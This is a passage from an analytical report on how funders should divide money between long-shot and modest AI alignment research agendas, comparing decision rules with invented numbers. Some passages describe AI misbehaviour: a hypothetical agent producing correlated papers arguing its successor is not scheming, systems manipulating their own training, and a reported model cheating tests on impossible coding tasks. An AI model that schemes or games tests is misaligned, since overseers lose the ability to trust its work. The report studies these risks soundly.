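Let *k* be M's known value, and let L's value lie between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, with *k* between them. The funder gives a share *s* of the budget to L and the rest to M. If L's value is *u*, the best choice would have been to give L everything, so the regret is (1 − *s*)(*u* − *k*). If L's value is *l*, the best choice would have been to give M everything, and the regret is *s*(*k* − *l*). Values in between produce less regret than one or other of these. Raising *s* reduces the first regret and increases the second,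 so the greater of the two is smallest when they are equal:

(1 − *s*)(*u* − *k*) = *s*(*k* − *l*), which gives *s* = (*u* − *k*) / (*u* − *l*).

L's share is (upper − known) / (upper − lower). In the invented example, this is (1.6 − 0.12) / (1.6 − 0.00016), or about 92.5%. The greatest regret with this split is 0.111 points, only slightly less than the 0.120 from giving L everything, but much less than the 1.48 from giving M everything.

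Manski also gives a formula for two uncertain options. If M's value could be anything from 0.06 to 0.18 points, and either agenda could be at its best while the other was at its worst, L's share under this formula would be about 90%.

Minimax regret can favour a long shot more than expected value does, even though it sounds like a cautious rule. The next table compares it with an average over a log-uniform range, which treats every factor of ten as equally likely. The lower limit is 0.001% throughout.

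| Upper limit on *p* (invented) | L's share under minimax regret | L's expected risk reduction, log-uniform | Agenda with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 0.174 points | L |
| 5% | 85% | 0.094 points | M |
| 2% | 62.5% | 0.042 points | M |
| 1% | 25% | 0.023 points | M |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.013 points | M |

If the upper limit on *p* is below 0.75%, M is better at every possible value of *p*, so ignoring L carries no regret. When the upper limit is 2%, minimax regret gives L most of the budget even though M has nearly three times L's expected value. If the funder cannot split the budget, minimax regret favours L when the upper limit is above about 1.5%, compared with about 6.6% for the log-uniform average.

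Minimax regret favors the long-shot agenda (L) over the modest one (M) because it compares the sizes of the two possible mistakes and ignores how likely each one is. A funder who wrongly backs L loses only M's small benefit, but one who wrongly backs M may lose L's much larger benefit.

Manski defends the rule because a choice with a small greatest regret is close to the best available in every possible state. But the split depends on how the funder values risk reduction. If they valued its logarithm, so that each doubling counted equally, his formula would give L about 48% instead of 92.5%. Maximin would still give L nothing, because it uses only the order of the results.

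Large fixed costs can also rule out splitting the funding, as Manski notes in *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008). A quarter of a grant may be too little to keep a research team together, and then the funder has to treat the choice as all or nothing.

### How a rejected option can change the choice

Minimax regret has an odd feature that the rules so far lack. Suppose the funder cannot split the budget, the upper limit on *p* is 1%, and only the two ends of the range are possible. M's greatest regret is then 0.04 points and L's is 0.12, so the funder picks M.

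Now someone proposes a third agenda, N, which would reduce the risk by 0.30 points in the case that is good for L but increase it by 0.10 points in the bad case.

| Agenda (invented) | Risk reduction, good case | Risk reduction, bad case | Greatest regret without N | Greatest regret with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| L | 0.16 | 0.00016 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| N | 0.30 | −0.10 | – | 0.22 |

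The funder rejects N because it has the greatest regret of the three, but now picks L instead of M. Adding N raises the best available result in the good case from 0.16 to 0.30 points, so M's regret in that case is now greater than L's regret in any case.

Nobody has learned anything new about L or M. An advocate of L could therefore win the grant by submitting a second, reckless proposal that nobody would fund. Funders of alignment research see many speculative proposals, so anyone who uses the rule faces this problem in practice.

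Mogensen and Thorstad compare this with elections in which adding a losing candidate changes the winner. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a carbon tax combined with clean-technology subsidies, and 40% prefer a tax alone. The combination wins. If the ballot instead offers two versions of the combination and its supporters split evenly between them, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins. Anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like, so the result should not depend on how they divide it.

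Lempert, Popper and Bankes, whose work *Tough enough?* discusses, defend the regret rule by saying that decision-makers want strategies that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives". That may explain why officials like the rule, but it is a weaker reason to use it when trying to prevent a catastrophe, because the harm is the same whether or not the decision looks foolish later.

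### Options that are good enough

Robust satisficing means choosing an option that does well enough across a wide range of possibilities, even if it is not the best in any of them. In the version Mogensen and Thorstad prefer, the decision-maker sets a fixed standard for expected value and chooses the option that meets it under the largest part of the set of probabilities. Because the standard is fixed, adding N cannot lead the decision-maker to choose L if they would not have chosen it before.

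The result depends on the standard, though. If the funder requires an expected risk reduction of at least 0.1 points, M always passes, while L passes only when *p* is above 0.625%, so M wins. If the funder requires 0.15 points, M never passes and L sometimes does, so L wins. An ambitious standard will always favour long shots, since modest agendas cannot meet it. If the funder required a cut in the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 19%, L would pass when *p* was at least 6.25%, and M never would.

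A related rule, Martin Starr's domain criterion, picks the option that is best in the largest part of the set, so the funder also has to decide how to measure the size of each part. L is better than M when *p* is between 0.75% and 10%. If the funder measures the range evenly in percentage points, that interval is 92.5% of it and the rule picks L. If every factor of ten counts equally, the interval is only 28% of the range and the rule picks M.

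Robust satisficing is associated with robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts simulate each policy in many possible futures and look for the conditions under which it does badly. They can then revise the policy and repeat the simulations.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe how Robalino and Lempert used the method in 2000 to compare carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two. Robalino and Lempert measured each policy's regret under 1,611 sets of assumptions. The combination could do better than taxes alone if people's preferences varied and clean technologies either became much cheaper at scale or spread as people learned from using them. Robalino and Lempert also mapped how the results depended on two uncertain probabilities, that climate damage would be high and that the economy would depart from standard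 assumptions about learning and scale. The combination was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large.

An analysis like this shows decision-makers which assumptions their choice depends on. For L and M, the break-even probability already shows much of this, because the choice depends on whether *p* is above 0.75%. A fuller analysis could also vary L's payoff, M's success probability and the time available. It would not settle the choice if some plausible assumptions still supported L and others supported M. No one can yet show that the method leads to better decisions over the long run because, as Mogensen and Thorstad point out, the tools are recent and the results of long-term policies take decades to appear.

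### How one study handled disagreeing experts

Research funders in other fields also face experts who disagree. Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020), in *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, studied how a government should divide its energy research budget when teams at Harvard, the University of Massachusetts (UMass) and the Italian institute FEEM had each surveyed experts and reached different conclusions about what the spending would achieve.

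The study covered five technologies: solar power, nuclear power, liquid biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture and storage. Each could receive low, medium or high funding, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible portfolios. For each portfolio, the researchers used each team's probabilities and a model of the world economy to estimate the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. They added the research spending, multiplied by four to reflect its full cost to society.

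They then removed every portfolio that was dominated, meaning that some other portfolio was at least as good according to all three teams and better according to at least one. Only 13 of the 243 remained. All 13 included high funding for electricity from biomass and at least medium funding for nuclear power, so a government could go ahead with both before deciding which team to believe.

The 13 portfolios differed on the other technologies, and the decision rules favoured different ones:

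| Rule | Solar | Biofuels | Carbon capture | Research spending per year | Total cost: Harvard | Total cost: FEEM | Total cost: UMass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, teams weighted equally | Low | Medium | Medium | $59 million | $21.8 trillion | $24.4 trillion | $15.2 trillion |
| Minimax regret | Medium | High | Medium | $78 million | $21.5 trillion | $24.2 trillion | $16.2 trillion |
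| Maximin | High | Low | High | $239 million | $21.3 trillion | $22.7 trillion | $20.0 trillion |

Maximin led to four times as much research spending as the equally weighted average. The worst case was FEEM's forecast of very expensive climate policy, and heavy research spending did most to reduce that cost. If UMass was right, the maximin portfolio would cost almost $5 trillion more than the best one. So a worst-case rule does not always favour the modest choice. It favours M over L only because L's worst case is achieving almost nothing, while M's value is known.

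Baker and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it relied on one economic model. Their method would not decide between L and M, because each is better at some values of *p* and so neither dominates. It could still shorten a longer list of agendas by removing any that were worse than another on every expert's estimates. If further evidence ruled out some of the experts' views, projects in every surviving portfolio would stay there, so a funder could support them immediately and focus further investigation on the rest.

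### Agendas that may do harm

So far L's worst case has been almost no benefit, but an alignment agenda could also make a catastrophe more likely. For instance, a better understanding of neural networks might help developers build powerful systems sooner, leaving less time for other safety work. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a short forum post, argues that people comparing agendas should consider how sure they are that progress would help at all. It names interpretability and research linking brains to computers as areas where progress might be dangerous, but it does not estimate how likely or large the harm would be.

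Suppose L also adds 0.5 points to the probability of catastrophe in the worst case, and its best case stays the same. L's value then ranges from about −0.5 to 1.6 points.

| Rule (invented example) | If L is harmless | If L may add 0.5 points of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | M | M |
| Hurwicz: weight on the best case needed to choose L | 7.5% | 29.5% |
| Minimax regret: L's share | 92.5% | 70.5% |
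| Minimax regret with an upper limit of 1%: L's share | 25% | 6% |
| Robust satisficing with a standard of 0.15 points | L | L |
| Expected value, log-uniform *p* | L | M if the chance of harm is above about 11% |

Minimax regret still gives L most of the budget when *p* could be as high as 10%. If the funder had to put the whole budget into one agenda, it would switch to M only if the possible harm exceeded about 1.36 points.

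Robust satisficing handles harm worst, because L still meets the standard in some cases and M never does, so the rule favors L no matter how much harm L might do in the other cases. The funder could fix this by adding a separate limit on acceptable harm, but would then have to decide where to set it.

Maximin has the opposite problem once M might do harm too. Developers might, for example, release a dangerous system earlier because they trusted M's monitoring too much. If M could add even 0.01 points of risk, funding neither agenda would have the best worst case. Almost any research could conceivably backfire, so a strict maximin funder might never support anything. Minimax regret avoids this because it also counts the regret of doing nothing. If M could reduce risk by 0.12 points or increase it by 0.05, a funder choosing only between M and nothing would regret wrongly refusing M more than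 wrongly funding it.

Possible harm favours M only if L is more likely to cause harm or would cause more of it, and a funder needs evidence about the particular agendas to know whether either is true. A 20% chance of adding 0.5 points of risk lowers any agenda's expected value by 0.1 points. If both agendas carried that risk, M's value would fall from 0.12 to 0.02 points and L's, on the log-uniform average, from 0.174 to 0.074, which would make L worth almost four times as much as M.

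### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians, who express uncertainty as probabilities and choose by expected value, say that these rules only move the disputed judgement from the probabilities to the limits of the range. The funder, who would not say how likely it was that *p* was several per cent, still had to decide whether the range should include 10%. Under minimax regret, lowering the upper limit from 10% to 1% cuts L's share from 92.5% to 25%.

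A funder with no view about *p* would have to let it range from 0 to 100%. Minimax regret would then give L more than 99% of the budget. It would do the same for the psychic mediums in *AI Safety via Luck* if they promised as large a payoff. To exclude them, the funder has to be certain that their chance of success is below the break-even point, which is a judgement about probability.

When the funder cannot split the budget between L and M, minimax regret favours L exactly when the midpoint of L's range is above M's value. An expected-value funder who thought every value of *p* in the range equally likely would make the same choice. Few people who find *p* hard to estimate would hold that belief, because it gives almost no probability to the sceptics' figures.

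Mogensen and Thorstad raise a similar worry about robust satisficing. Measuring the share of the set of probabilities under which an option passes looks like giving probabilities to the probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage argued that anyone who does this can average them into a single probability. One answer is that the evidence may be too vague to support any exact figure, in which case no member of the set is the correct probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive people will find this, and they note that advocates of these methods often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists.

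The rules are easier to defend when the limits come from data. Manski gives the example of a drug that researchers have tested at only some doses. If a higher dose never makes the drug less effective or its side effects rarer, the trial results put limits on what an untested dose can do. The planner can defend those limits without claiming to know where between them the truth lies, and a single probability would add a claim that the data do not support. L has no comparable data, so its limits of 0.001% and 10% are opinions, as a Bayesian's weights would be.

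The Bayesian calculation is also sensitive to the upper limit, but its weights let the funder use evidence that doesn't rule anything out. If new results implied a 50% chance that L is impossible, M would come out ahead in the log-uniform average. Minimax regret would still give L 92.5%, because a *p* of 10% would remain possible. A funder who finds 10% barely credible can give it a small weight in an average, but under minimax regret must either count it in full or exclude it.

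## Why a field might fund both kinds

Of the decision rules so far, only minimax regret splits a budget between long shot L and modest agenda M. The others give the whole budget to one agenda. That seems reckless to many people when the budget belongs to a whole field, and they often borrow an argument from finance. An investor who puts all their money into the share with the highest expected return can lose all of it, so sensible investors hold many shares. Similarly, a field that funds only its most promising agenda has nothing left if that agenda fails.

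### Why the comparison with investing breaks down

Investors diversify to reduce variance, which is how widely results spread around their average. They accept a slightly lower average return in exchange because losing $100,000 usually hurts a person more than gaining $100,000 helps.

A funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe has no such reason to give up some chance of survival for lower variance, because only the chance of survival matters. Suppose that returns are proportional to funding, so half the budget buys half the chance of success. If L's success probability is spread log-uniformly from 0.001% to 10%, spending the whole budget on L gives an 80.174% chance of survival, spending it all on M gives 80.12%, and an even split gives 80.147%. Compared with backing L alone, the split raises the chance that some of the research succeeds from about 1% to about 30%, but it makes survival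 less likely.

This is a good reply to anyone who values diversification for its own sake. But it assumes that returns are proportional to funding and that the value of one agenda doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Neither assumption is likely to be true of a whole research field.

### Diminishing returns

The first few researchers on an agenda take the best ideas, so later ones have to work on less promising questions. When returns diminish like this, a funder does best by moving money between agendas until the last dollar given to each does the same amount of good.

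Suppose each doubling of an agenda's funding adds the same amount of value, and that this amount is proportional to the agenda's expected risk reduction in the invented example, 0.174 points for L and 0.12 for M. If L gets a share *s* of the budget, the funder should maximise

0.174 × ln(*s*) + 0.12 × ln(1 − *s*).

The last dollar given to L does as much good as the last dollar given to M when 0.174 / *s* = 0.12 / (1 − *s*), where *s* is L's share of the budget. This gives *s* = 0.174 / 0.294, so L gets about 59% of the budget and M gets 41%.

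The split depends on the shape of the curve. If value grows with the square root of funding instead, L gets 68% of the money, and the split reduces risk by 0.211 points, compared with 0.174 from spending everything on L.

| The funder's beliefs about L (invented) | L's expected risk reduction | L's share: proportional returns | L's share: logarithmic returns | L's share: square-root returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
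| Log-uniform, 0.001% to 10% | 0.174 points | 100% | 59% | 68% |
| Half the weight on the goal being impossible | 0.087 points | 0 | 42% | 34% |
| Upper limit cut to 1% | 0.023 points | 0 | 16% | 4% |

If returns are proportional to funding, a small change in the funder's beliefs can move the entire budget from one agenda to the other. If returns diminish, the budget shifts gradually, so an error about L's chances does less harm.

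However, using either curve partly assumes that a field should fund both kinds of agenda. Under both curves, the first dollar given to an agenda is so valuable that the best split always funds every agenda, however poor. A real agenda may need a minimum sum before it produces anything.

The calculation also applies to all funders' combined spending. Suppose a funder has $10 million and returns are logarithmic. If nobody else supports either agenda, L should get $5.9 million and M $4.1 million. If others have already given each agenda $25 million, all $10 million should go to L, because even then L will have less than 59% of the total. If others have given L $40 million and M $10 million, all of it should go to M. So a small funder can be right to support only one agenda even though the field should fund both, but it needs to know how much others are giving to each.

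### Who is available to do the work

Researchers have different strengths, so a field can gain from funding both agendas even if one is better for the average researcher. Suppose a mathematician would remove 0.003 points of risk by working on L and 0.001 by working on M, while an engineer would remove 0.001 on L and 0.002 on M. L has the higher average, but sending both people to L removes 0.004 points, while sending the mathematician to L and the engineer to M removes 0.005.

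The scarcest people may be those who can run an agenda. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) argues that the field mainly lacks "research leads", who have their own account of the danger and of how their work would reduce it. He thinks engineers and other contributors are easier to train or hire. He reports that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shrank partly because it could not train or hire more research managers, so money alone would not have let it double its output.

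Kidd wrote this as a list of points for discussion, and his examples are a few organisations he knew. But if he is right, funders are often choosing between particular people with particular ideas. Someone who could lead L might be a mediocre addition to M, and a funder who moved them to M to improve the odds of success would lose most of what they could contribute.

### When one success is enough

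Two long shots that would each remove 80% of the risk are worth less than twice as much as one, because if both succeed there may be little left for the second to do. Suppose a second success adds nothing at all. Then *n* independent long shots, each with success probability *p*, reduce the risk by

16 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) points on average,

where the expression in brackets is the chance that at least one succeeds. If *p* is L's mean of 1.09%, the first long shot is worth 0.174 points and the hundredth about 0.059.

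M also loses value as long shots accumulate, since it removes 1% of whatever risk remains. Allowing for this, and if every agenda costs the same, each of the first 108 long shots adds more than M would, and the 109th is the first to add less. Redundancy alone is therefore a weak reason to fund modest agendas while long shots are as unlikely to succeed as L. Most of them will fail, so they seldom duplicate each other's success.

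Modest agendas have a different limit. If each success removes 1% of the remaining risk, 80 successes do not remove 80% of it. They leave 0.99^80 of it, or about 45%. Removing 80% takes

ln(0.2) / ln(0.99) ≈ 160 successes,

and at M's 60% success rate that means funding about 267 agendas. A field that hopes to get most of its safety from small contributions needs a great many of them, and needs them to keep working on the same systems at the same time.

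So far this report has treated L and M as substitutes, but they can also help each other. Suppose L will take ten years. If a less advanced system causes a catastrophe in the fifth year, L's result will come too late, so monitoring and similar methods have to prevent one until L is ready. In the extreme case, where the work is useless unless both agendas succeed and each agenda's chance of success is proportional to its funding, the value of a split is proportional to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is one agenda's share of the funding. This value is zero if either agenda gets everything and highest when each gets half. Few pairs of agendas depend on each other so completely, but a long shot that needs many years does depend on other work to prevent a catastrophe in the meantime.

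### Agendas that fail together

The figure of 108 long shots is based on the assumption that each one's difficulty is unrelated to the others'. But they may share a cause of failure, such as alignment being much harder than anyone expects. To see how this matters, we can compare 100 long shots whose success probabilities are drawn independently from L's distribution with 100 that all share a single unknown probability drawn from it.

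| One hundred long shots (invented) | Expected number of successes | Chance of at least one success | Expected risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has its own *p* | 1.09 | 66% | 10.6 points |
| All share one unknown *p* | 1.09 | 31% | 5.0 points |

The expected number of successes is the same, but with a shared *p*, successes tend to occur together. If *p* is 5%, about five long shots succeed and four of them are surplus. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance that any succeed is only about one in ten.

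A shared *p* also changes how many long shots are worth funding. Each of the first ten still adds more than M, but the eleventh adds less, because in more than a third of the cases where it would succeed, one of the first ten already has. The funder should back about ten long shots if they are all difficult for the same reason, and more than a hundred if their difficulties are unrelated. Real agendas will fall somewhere in between.

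Correlated failures weaken modest agendas too. Three monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss 0.1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same actions.

AI systems now do a growing part of alignment research, which could make errors in that research more alike. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical AI agent that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Readers who treat the papers as independent will feel very safe. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten can be misleading.

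Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper halves the odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance to about 0.1%. But if there is still a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is wrong, in which case they show nothing, the chance of scheming is about 5%, fifty times what readers would have estimated.

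Bowkis and colleagues give three sources of correlation. AI agents share internal weights, training data and training methods; human reviewers share biases; and different pieces of research share assumptions and techniques. Some correlations are hard to find because a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are. New capabilities can also create correlations suddenly. If an AI system learned to manipulate its own training, every result that had assumed it could not would fail together.

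Their paper is about judging whether a system is safe, but the same sources of error affect a research portfolio. AI agents may let a funder pay for 100 agendas where it could once afford ten. If copies of the same model work on all 100, they may behave more like the second row of the table than the first. The paper also lists dividing resources between research directions as a task that people find hard to check, so taking an AI agent's advice about what to fund could bring the same errors into the choice of agendas.

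### Covering different assumptions

If the agendas in a portfolio might all fail for the same reason, the best addition is one that would work where the others would not. Kidd recommends agendas with "decorrelated failure modes". He adds that a field facing a short deadline should run more of them at once, since there may not be time to try them one after another.

Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, suggests comparing agendas by their assumptions about future AI. Researchers who expect it to resemble present systems can test safety methods on those systems, while those who do not are more likely to work from theory. Researchers also disagree about whether to specify human preferences directly or have a system learn them from data, and about whether a unified system would be easier to make safe than one with many separate parts. On this view, an agenda is worth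 pursuing if it extends the range of reasonable assumptions that the field covers. Krakovna defends the highly theoretical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, on these grounds. Many people doubted the work, but no other group was exploring the same combination of assumptions.

Funding agendas built on different assumptions can raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose there is a 70% chance that advanced AI will resemble today's systems and a 30% chance that it will not. An agenda built on the correct assumption has a 5% chance of success, an agenda built on the wrong one has none, and one success is enough. The first agenda on the likelier assumption adds 3.5 percentage points to the chance of a success, while the first on the other adds 1.5. But each further agenda on the same assumption adds less, and the eighteenth on the likelier one would add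 only 1.46 points. A field that already has seventeen agendas on the likelier assumption and none on the other should therefore fund its next one on the other.

The argument does not justify funding work on every neglected assumption, so someone still has to decide which assumptions are reasonable. If the less likely assumption had a 1% chance of being true, its first agenda would add 0.05 points, and would be worth funding only once the field had more than 80 agendas based on the more likely assumption.

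A funder also cannot cover possibilities that nobody has thought of. Krakovna's 2017 list of neglected assumptions included systems built from many modules and less popular ways of training AI agents, but not large language models, which became the main route to more capable AI within a few years. Yet some of the older work became relevant again. Krakovna expected advanced systems trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, to find ever more inventive ways of gaming those rewards. Developers now use reinforcement learning on language models, and Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. If the field had dropped research on reward gaming when language models arrived, it would have had to start again.

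### The case for concentrating

Splitting the budget can be worse than funding either agenda alone if one of them is worth little until it is nearly finished. Suppose L needs at least 80% of the budget to have any chance of success, while M's returns stay proportional to its funding. Under the split that was best with logarithmic returns, L's 59% now achieves nothing and M's 41% reduces risk by 0.049 points. Spending everything on M would reduce risk by 0.12 points, and spending everything on L would reduce it by 0.174 points.

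A research programme with several necessary parts can have the same problem without a sharp threshold. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes its plan as a pipeline that needs several ingredients. If an agenda has four necessary parts, and the chance of completing each is proportional to funding, halving the budget cuts the chance of completing all four to a sixteenth of what it was. ARC's programme is probably less extreme, since its existing estimators for simple networks are useful without the other parts.

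Some alignment researchers suggest that the field as a whole may face increasing returns. If alignment methods reduce risk only once they are fully mature, and maturing them is very hard, then ten half-developed methods are worth less than one complete method. In that case, the field should work on the kind of AI that developers are most likely to build, even though this will leave it unprepared for other kinds. Research is also difficult to do alone, so a second or third person on an agenda may add more than the first.

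How far this supports concentration depends on the size at which returns stop increasing. If that size is one good team, the field can still fund many agendas, provided each gets a whole team. Kidd thinks alignment organisations should stay small, because growing faster than they can manage research dilutes their vision. That suggests returns stop increasing at a small size. But some agendas need expensive computing or years of coordinated engineering, and for those the size could exceed what a single funder can afford.

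So increasing returns are a good reason not to give every agenda a small grant, but they are a reason to choose between L and M only if the budget is too small to support both properly. That may be the case for a foundation that can pay for only one team, but a field that can pay for fifty can support both.

### Looking for unusual ideas

A field can also fund too few long shots because nobody is proposing them. AE Studio, a software company that does its own alignment research, calls its strategy "neglected approaches". It thinks researchers have explored only a small fraction of the plausible ideas, so it pursues several that few others are working on, expecting most to fail.

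The arguments from diminishing returns and correlation both favor neglected agendas. An agenda with no other researchers still has its easiest questions left, and it may not share the weaknesses of popular ones. But an agenda can be neglected because many competent people looked at it and saw that it would not work. Neglect makes work on a plausible idea more valuable, but it is weak evidence that the idea is plausible.

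Producing original agendas on purpose is also hard. In 2022 Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran an incubator called Refine to help newcomers develop alignment agendas unlike the existing ones. Its organiser later judged that it had largely failed at this. The result suggests that a funder cannot simply commission new long shots when the portfolio looks too narrow, although one small group working for a few months cannot show that the idea is hopeless.

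People who set out to be different may also give up careful reasoning too early. When researchers with different backgrounds independently arrive at the same problem, their agreement is some evidence that the problem matters, and pushing one of them towards a less promising question for the sake of variety would waste that evidence. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they all read the same essays or need money from the same foundation. A funder who sees ten similar proposals should therefore find out how the applicants arrived at their ideas.

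Krakovna mentions that funders could add variety, without asking anyone to be unusual, by rejecting the poor proposals and choosing among the rest by lottery. Reviewers often share tastes, so picking their favourites can fill a portfolio with similar work. A lottery loses little if reviewers can recognise a bad proposal but cannot reliably rank the good ones. This is likely for long shots whose estimated chances can be wrong by factors of ten. But if reviewers can tell a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance, a lottery will often discard the better proposal.

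### Dividing money between worldviews

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky proposed a broader kind of diversification for the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Under worldview diversification, a funder puts substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, instead of combining them all in a single calculation. A worldview here is a set of connected beliefs about what matters and how to improve it.

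A funder choosing between L and M might take two worldviews seriously. On the first, present methods will mostly be enough and L has a 0.01% chance of success. On the second, present methods will struggle and L has a 10% chance. Suppose the funder gives 80% credence to the first worldview and 20% to the second, and M is worth 0.12 points on both. L's average value is then 0.32 points, more than two and a half times M's. If returns are proportional to spending, maximizing expected value means giving L the whole budget. A funder who instead divided the budget by credence would give M 80% and L 20%, because M is worth more on the first worldview and L is worth more on the second.

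Dividing the budget by credence reduces the risk by an expected 0.16 points, half of what funding L alone would achieve. Diminishing returns narrow this gap but don't close it. With square-root returns, the best split gives L 88% of the budget and reduces the risk by 0.34 points, compared with 0.25 for the division by credence.

Karnofsky had other reasons for the approach besides diminishing returns. A funder that works in several areas builds up staff and knowledge in each, so it can change course if its views change. He also imagined the worldviews as parties to an agreement made before they knew which of them would see the larger opportunities. Each might accept a guaranteed share of the money in exchange for giving up the chance to take it all. This appeals to someone who distrusts the 10% estimate, because the whole budget can't be allocated on the basis of one large number.

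This approach is weak because it is unclear what counts as a separate worldview. L's supporters might split into those who trust mathematical proofs, those who trust theories of neural networks and those who expect a conceptual breakthrough, and each group might then ask for its own share. Dividing funds by credence prevents this only if the three groups split the original 20%. If every plausible worldview gets a minimum amount, splitting one into three triples its minimum.

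### How funders spread their money

Alignment funders explain their choices more by each proposal's subject and merits than by a fixed share of funding for long shots. In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited technical safety research in its *Request for Proposals*. The request presented misaligned AI as a risk to plan for immediately, because many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade. Such a short timeline favours work that will be ready soon, but it also leaves less time to try a long shot after other methods have failed.

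MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page for people who want to train with the foundation's technical safety team, says that trainees write assessments of possible grant projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability. In the invented example, importance corresponds fairly closely to the payoff, tractability to the chance of success, and neglectedness to how far returns have already diminished. But scores for single projects do not show which projects would fail for the same reason. Two long shots with identical scores may or may not depend on the same doubtful theory, and a funder has to compare them directly to find out.

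The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a grant programme that began in 2025, invites work from fields as different as computational complexity theory and cognitive science. Researchers with such different training are less likely to make the same mistakes. But any discipline can produce both long shots and modest agendas, so funding many disciplines does not by itself balance the two.

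At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn finances, several recommenders each state how much value an applicant would get from successive amounts of money, and the fund combines their answers. The fund has said that it generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This gives a long shot a chance if it convinces one knowledgeable person, but it also exposes the fund to the optimizer's curse, because the most enthusiastic of several recommenders is likely to be too optimistic.

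Having many funds does not guarantee independent judgement either. According to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a fund that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026 is getting its initial money from Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. Moskovitz is also Coefficient Giving's main donor. Separate staff may make different choices, but an applicant whose idea these donors dislike has fewer places to apply than the number of funds suggests.

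A funder who wanted a simple safeguard could reserve part of the budget for long shots. In the invented example with square-root returns, giving M the whole budget would reduce risk by 0.12 points. Suppose instead that L gets a fixed 20% and M gets the rest. If L's success probability ranges up to 10%, the total reduction rises to 0.185 points, a gain of more than half. If the upper limit is only 1%, the total falls to 0.118 points, a loss of about 2%. The loss is small because the last fifth of M's budget was doing relatively little good.

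That favourable result holds only if a fifth of the budget is enough for L to make progress. If L needs a whole team and the reserve pays for half of one, the money is wasted. To avoid this, several funders could combine their reserves, or one could give its reserve to a single long shot instead of dividing it among five.

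## Funding long shots in stages

A funder who sets money aside for a long shot can spend it in stages. A small first grant can pay for work that shows how promising the agenda is, and the funder can then continue or stop. Decision theorists call the resulting improvement in the expected outcome the value of information. It is above zero only if some possible finding would change the funder's decision.

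Suppose again that L's success probability *p* is log-uniform between 0.001% and 10%, and that a pilot project would reveal which factor of ten it lies in. There is a 25% chance that *p* is between 1% and 10%. Its average in that band is 3.9%, which makes L worth 0.625 points. In each lower band the average is 0.39% or less, well below the break-even probability of 0.75%, so the funder would switch to modest agenda M and get 0.12 points. The expected risk reduction is

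0.25 × 0.625 + 0.75 × 0.12 = 0.246 points.

Without the pilot, the funder's best choice is to back L, which yields 0.174 points. If returns are proportional to funding and the pilot uses a share *c* of the budget, the rest yields (1 − *c*) × 0.246 points. This falls to 0.174 when *c* is about 29%, so the pilot is worth up to about 29% of the budget.

The whole gain from funding in stages comes from being able to stop funding L after a bad result and move the money to M. A good result doesn't change the decision, because the funder would have backed L anyway.

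A pilot can be worth funding even when the full agenda is not. If there is a 50% chance that L's goal is impossible, L is worth 0.087 points and M is the better choice. But there is a 12.5% chance that *p* is above 1%, and a pilot that could detect this would raise the expected risk reduction from 0.12 to 0.183 points, which makes it worth up to 34% of the budget. If *p* cannot be higher than 1%, the same pilot is worthless, because M would be better whatever order of magnitude it found for *p*.

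### When the pilot can be wrong

Real pilots are less reliable. Suppose this one only indicates whether *p* is above 1%, and is equally likely to be right in either case.

| Pilot's accuracy (invented) | Expected risk reduction, before the pilot's cost | Most the pilot is worth, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.246 points | 29% |
| 90% | 0.226 points | 23% |
| 80% | 0.207 points | 16% |
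| 70% | 0.187 points | 7% |
| 60% | 0.174 points | 0 |

If the pilot is 60% accurate, L is still worth 0.133 points after a bad result, so the funder would back L either way and might as well skip the pilot. The pilot is useful only if it is more than about 64% accurate.

Dropping L when *p* is above 1% loses 0.505 points on average, while continuing with L when *p* is lower loses only 0.097. A lenient pilot that always passes L when *p* is above 1%, but also passes it 40% of the time when *p* is lower, gives 0.217 points. A strict pilot that always fails L when *p* is below 1%, but also fails it 40% of the time when *p* is higher, gives 0.196. So the first review of a long shot should be fairly easy to pass.

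### Which agenda to try first

A funder who can try several agendas in turn also has to choose the order. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solves a version of this problem. In its example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop either or both of two technologies, but will use only one.

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of development | 15 | 20 |
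| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, with equal chances | 240 with a 20% chance, otherwise 0 |
| Expected value if developed alone, at 10% interest per period | 55.5 | 19.7 |

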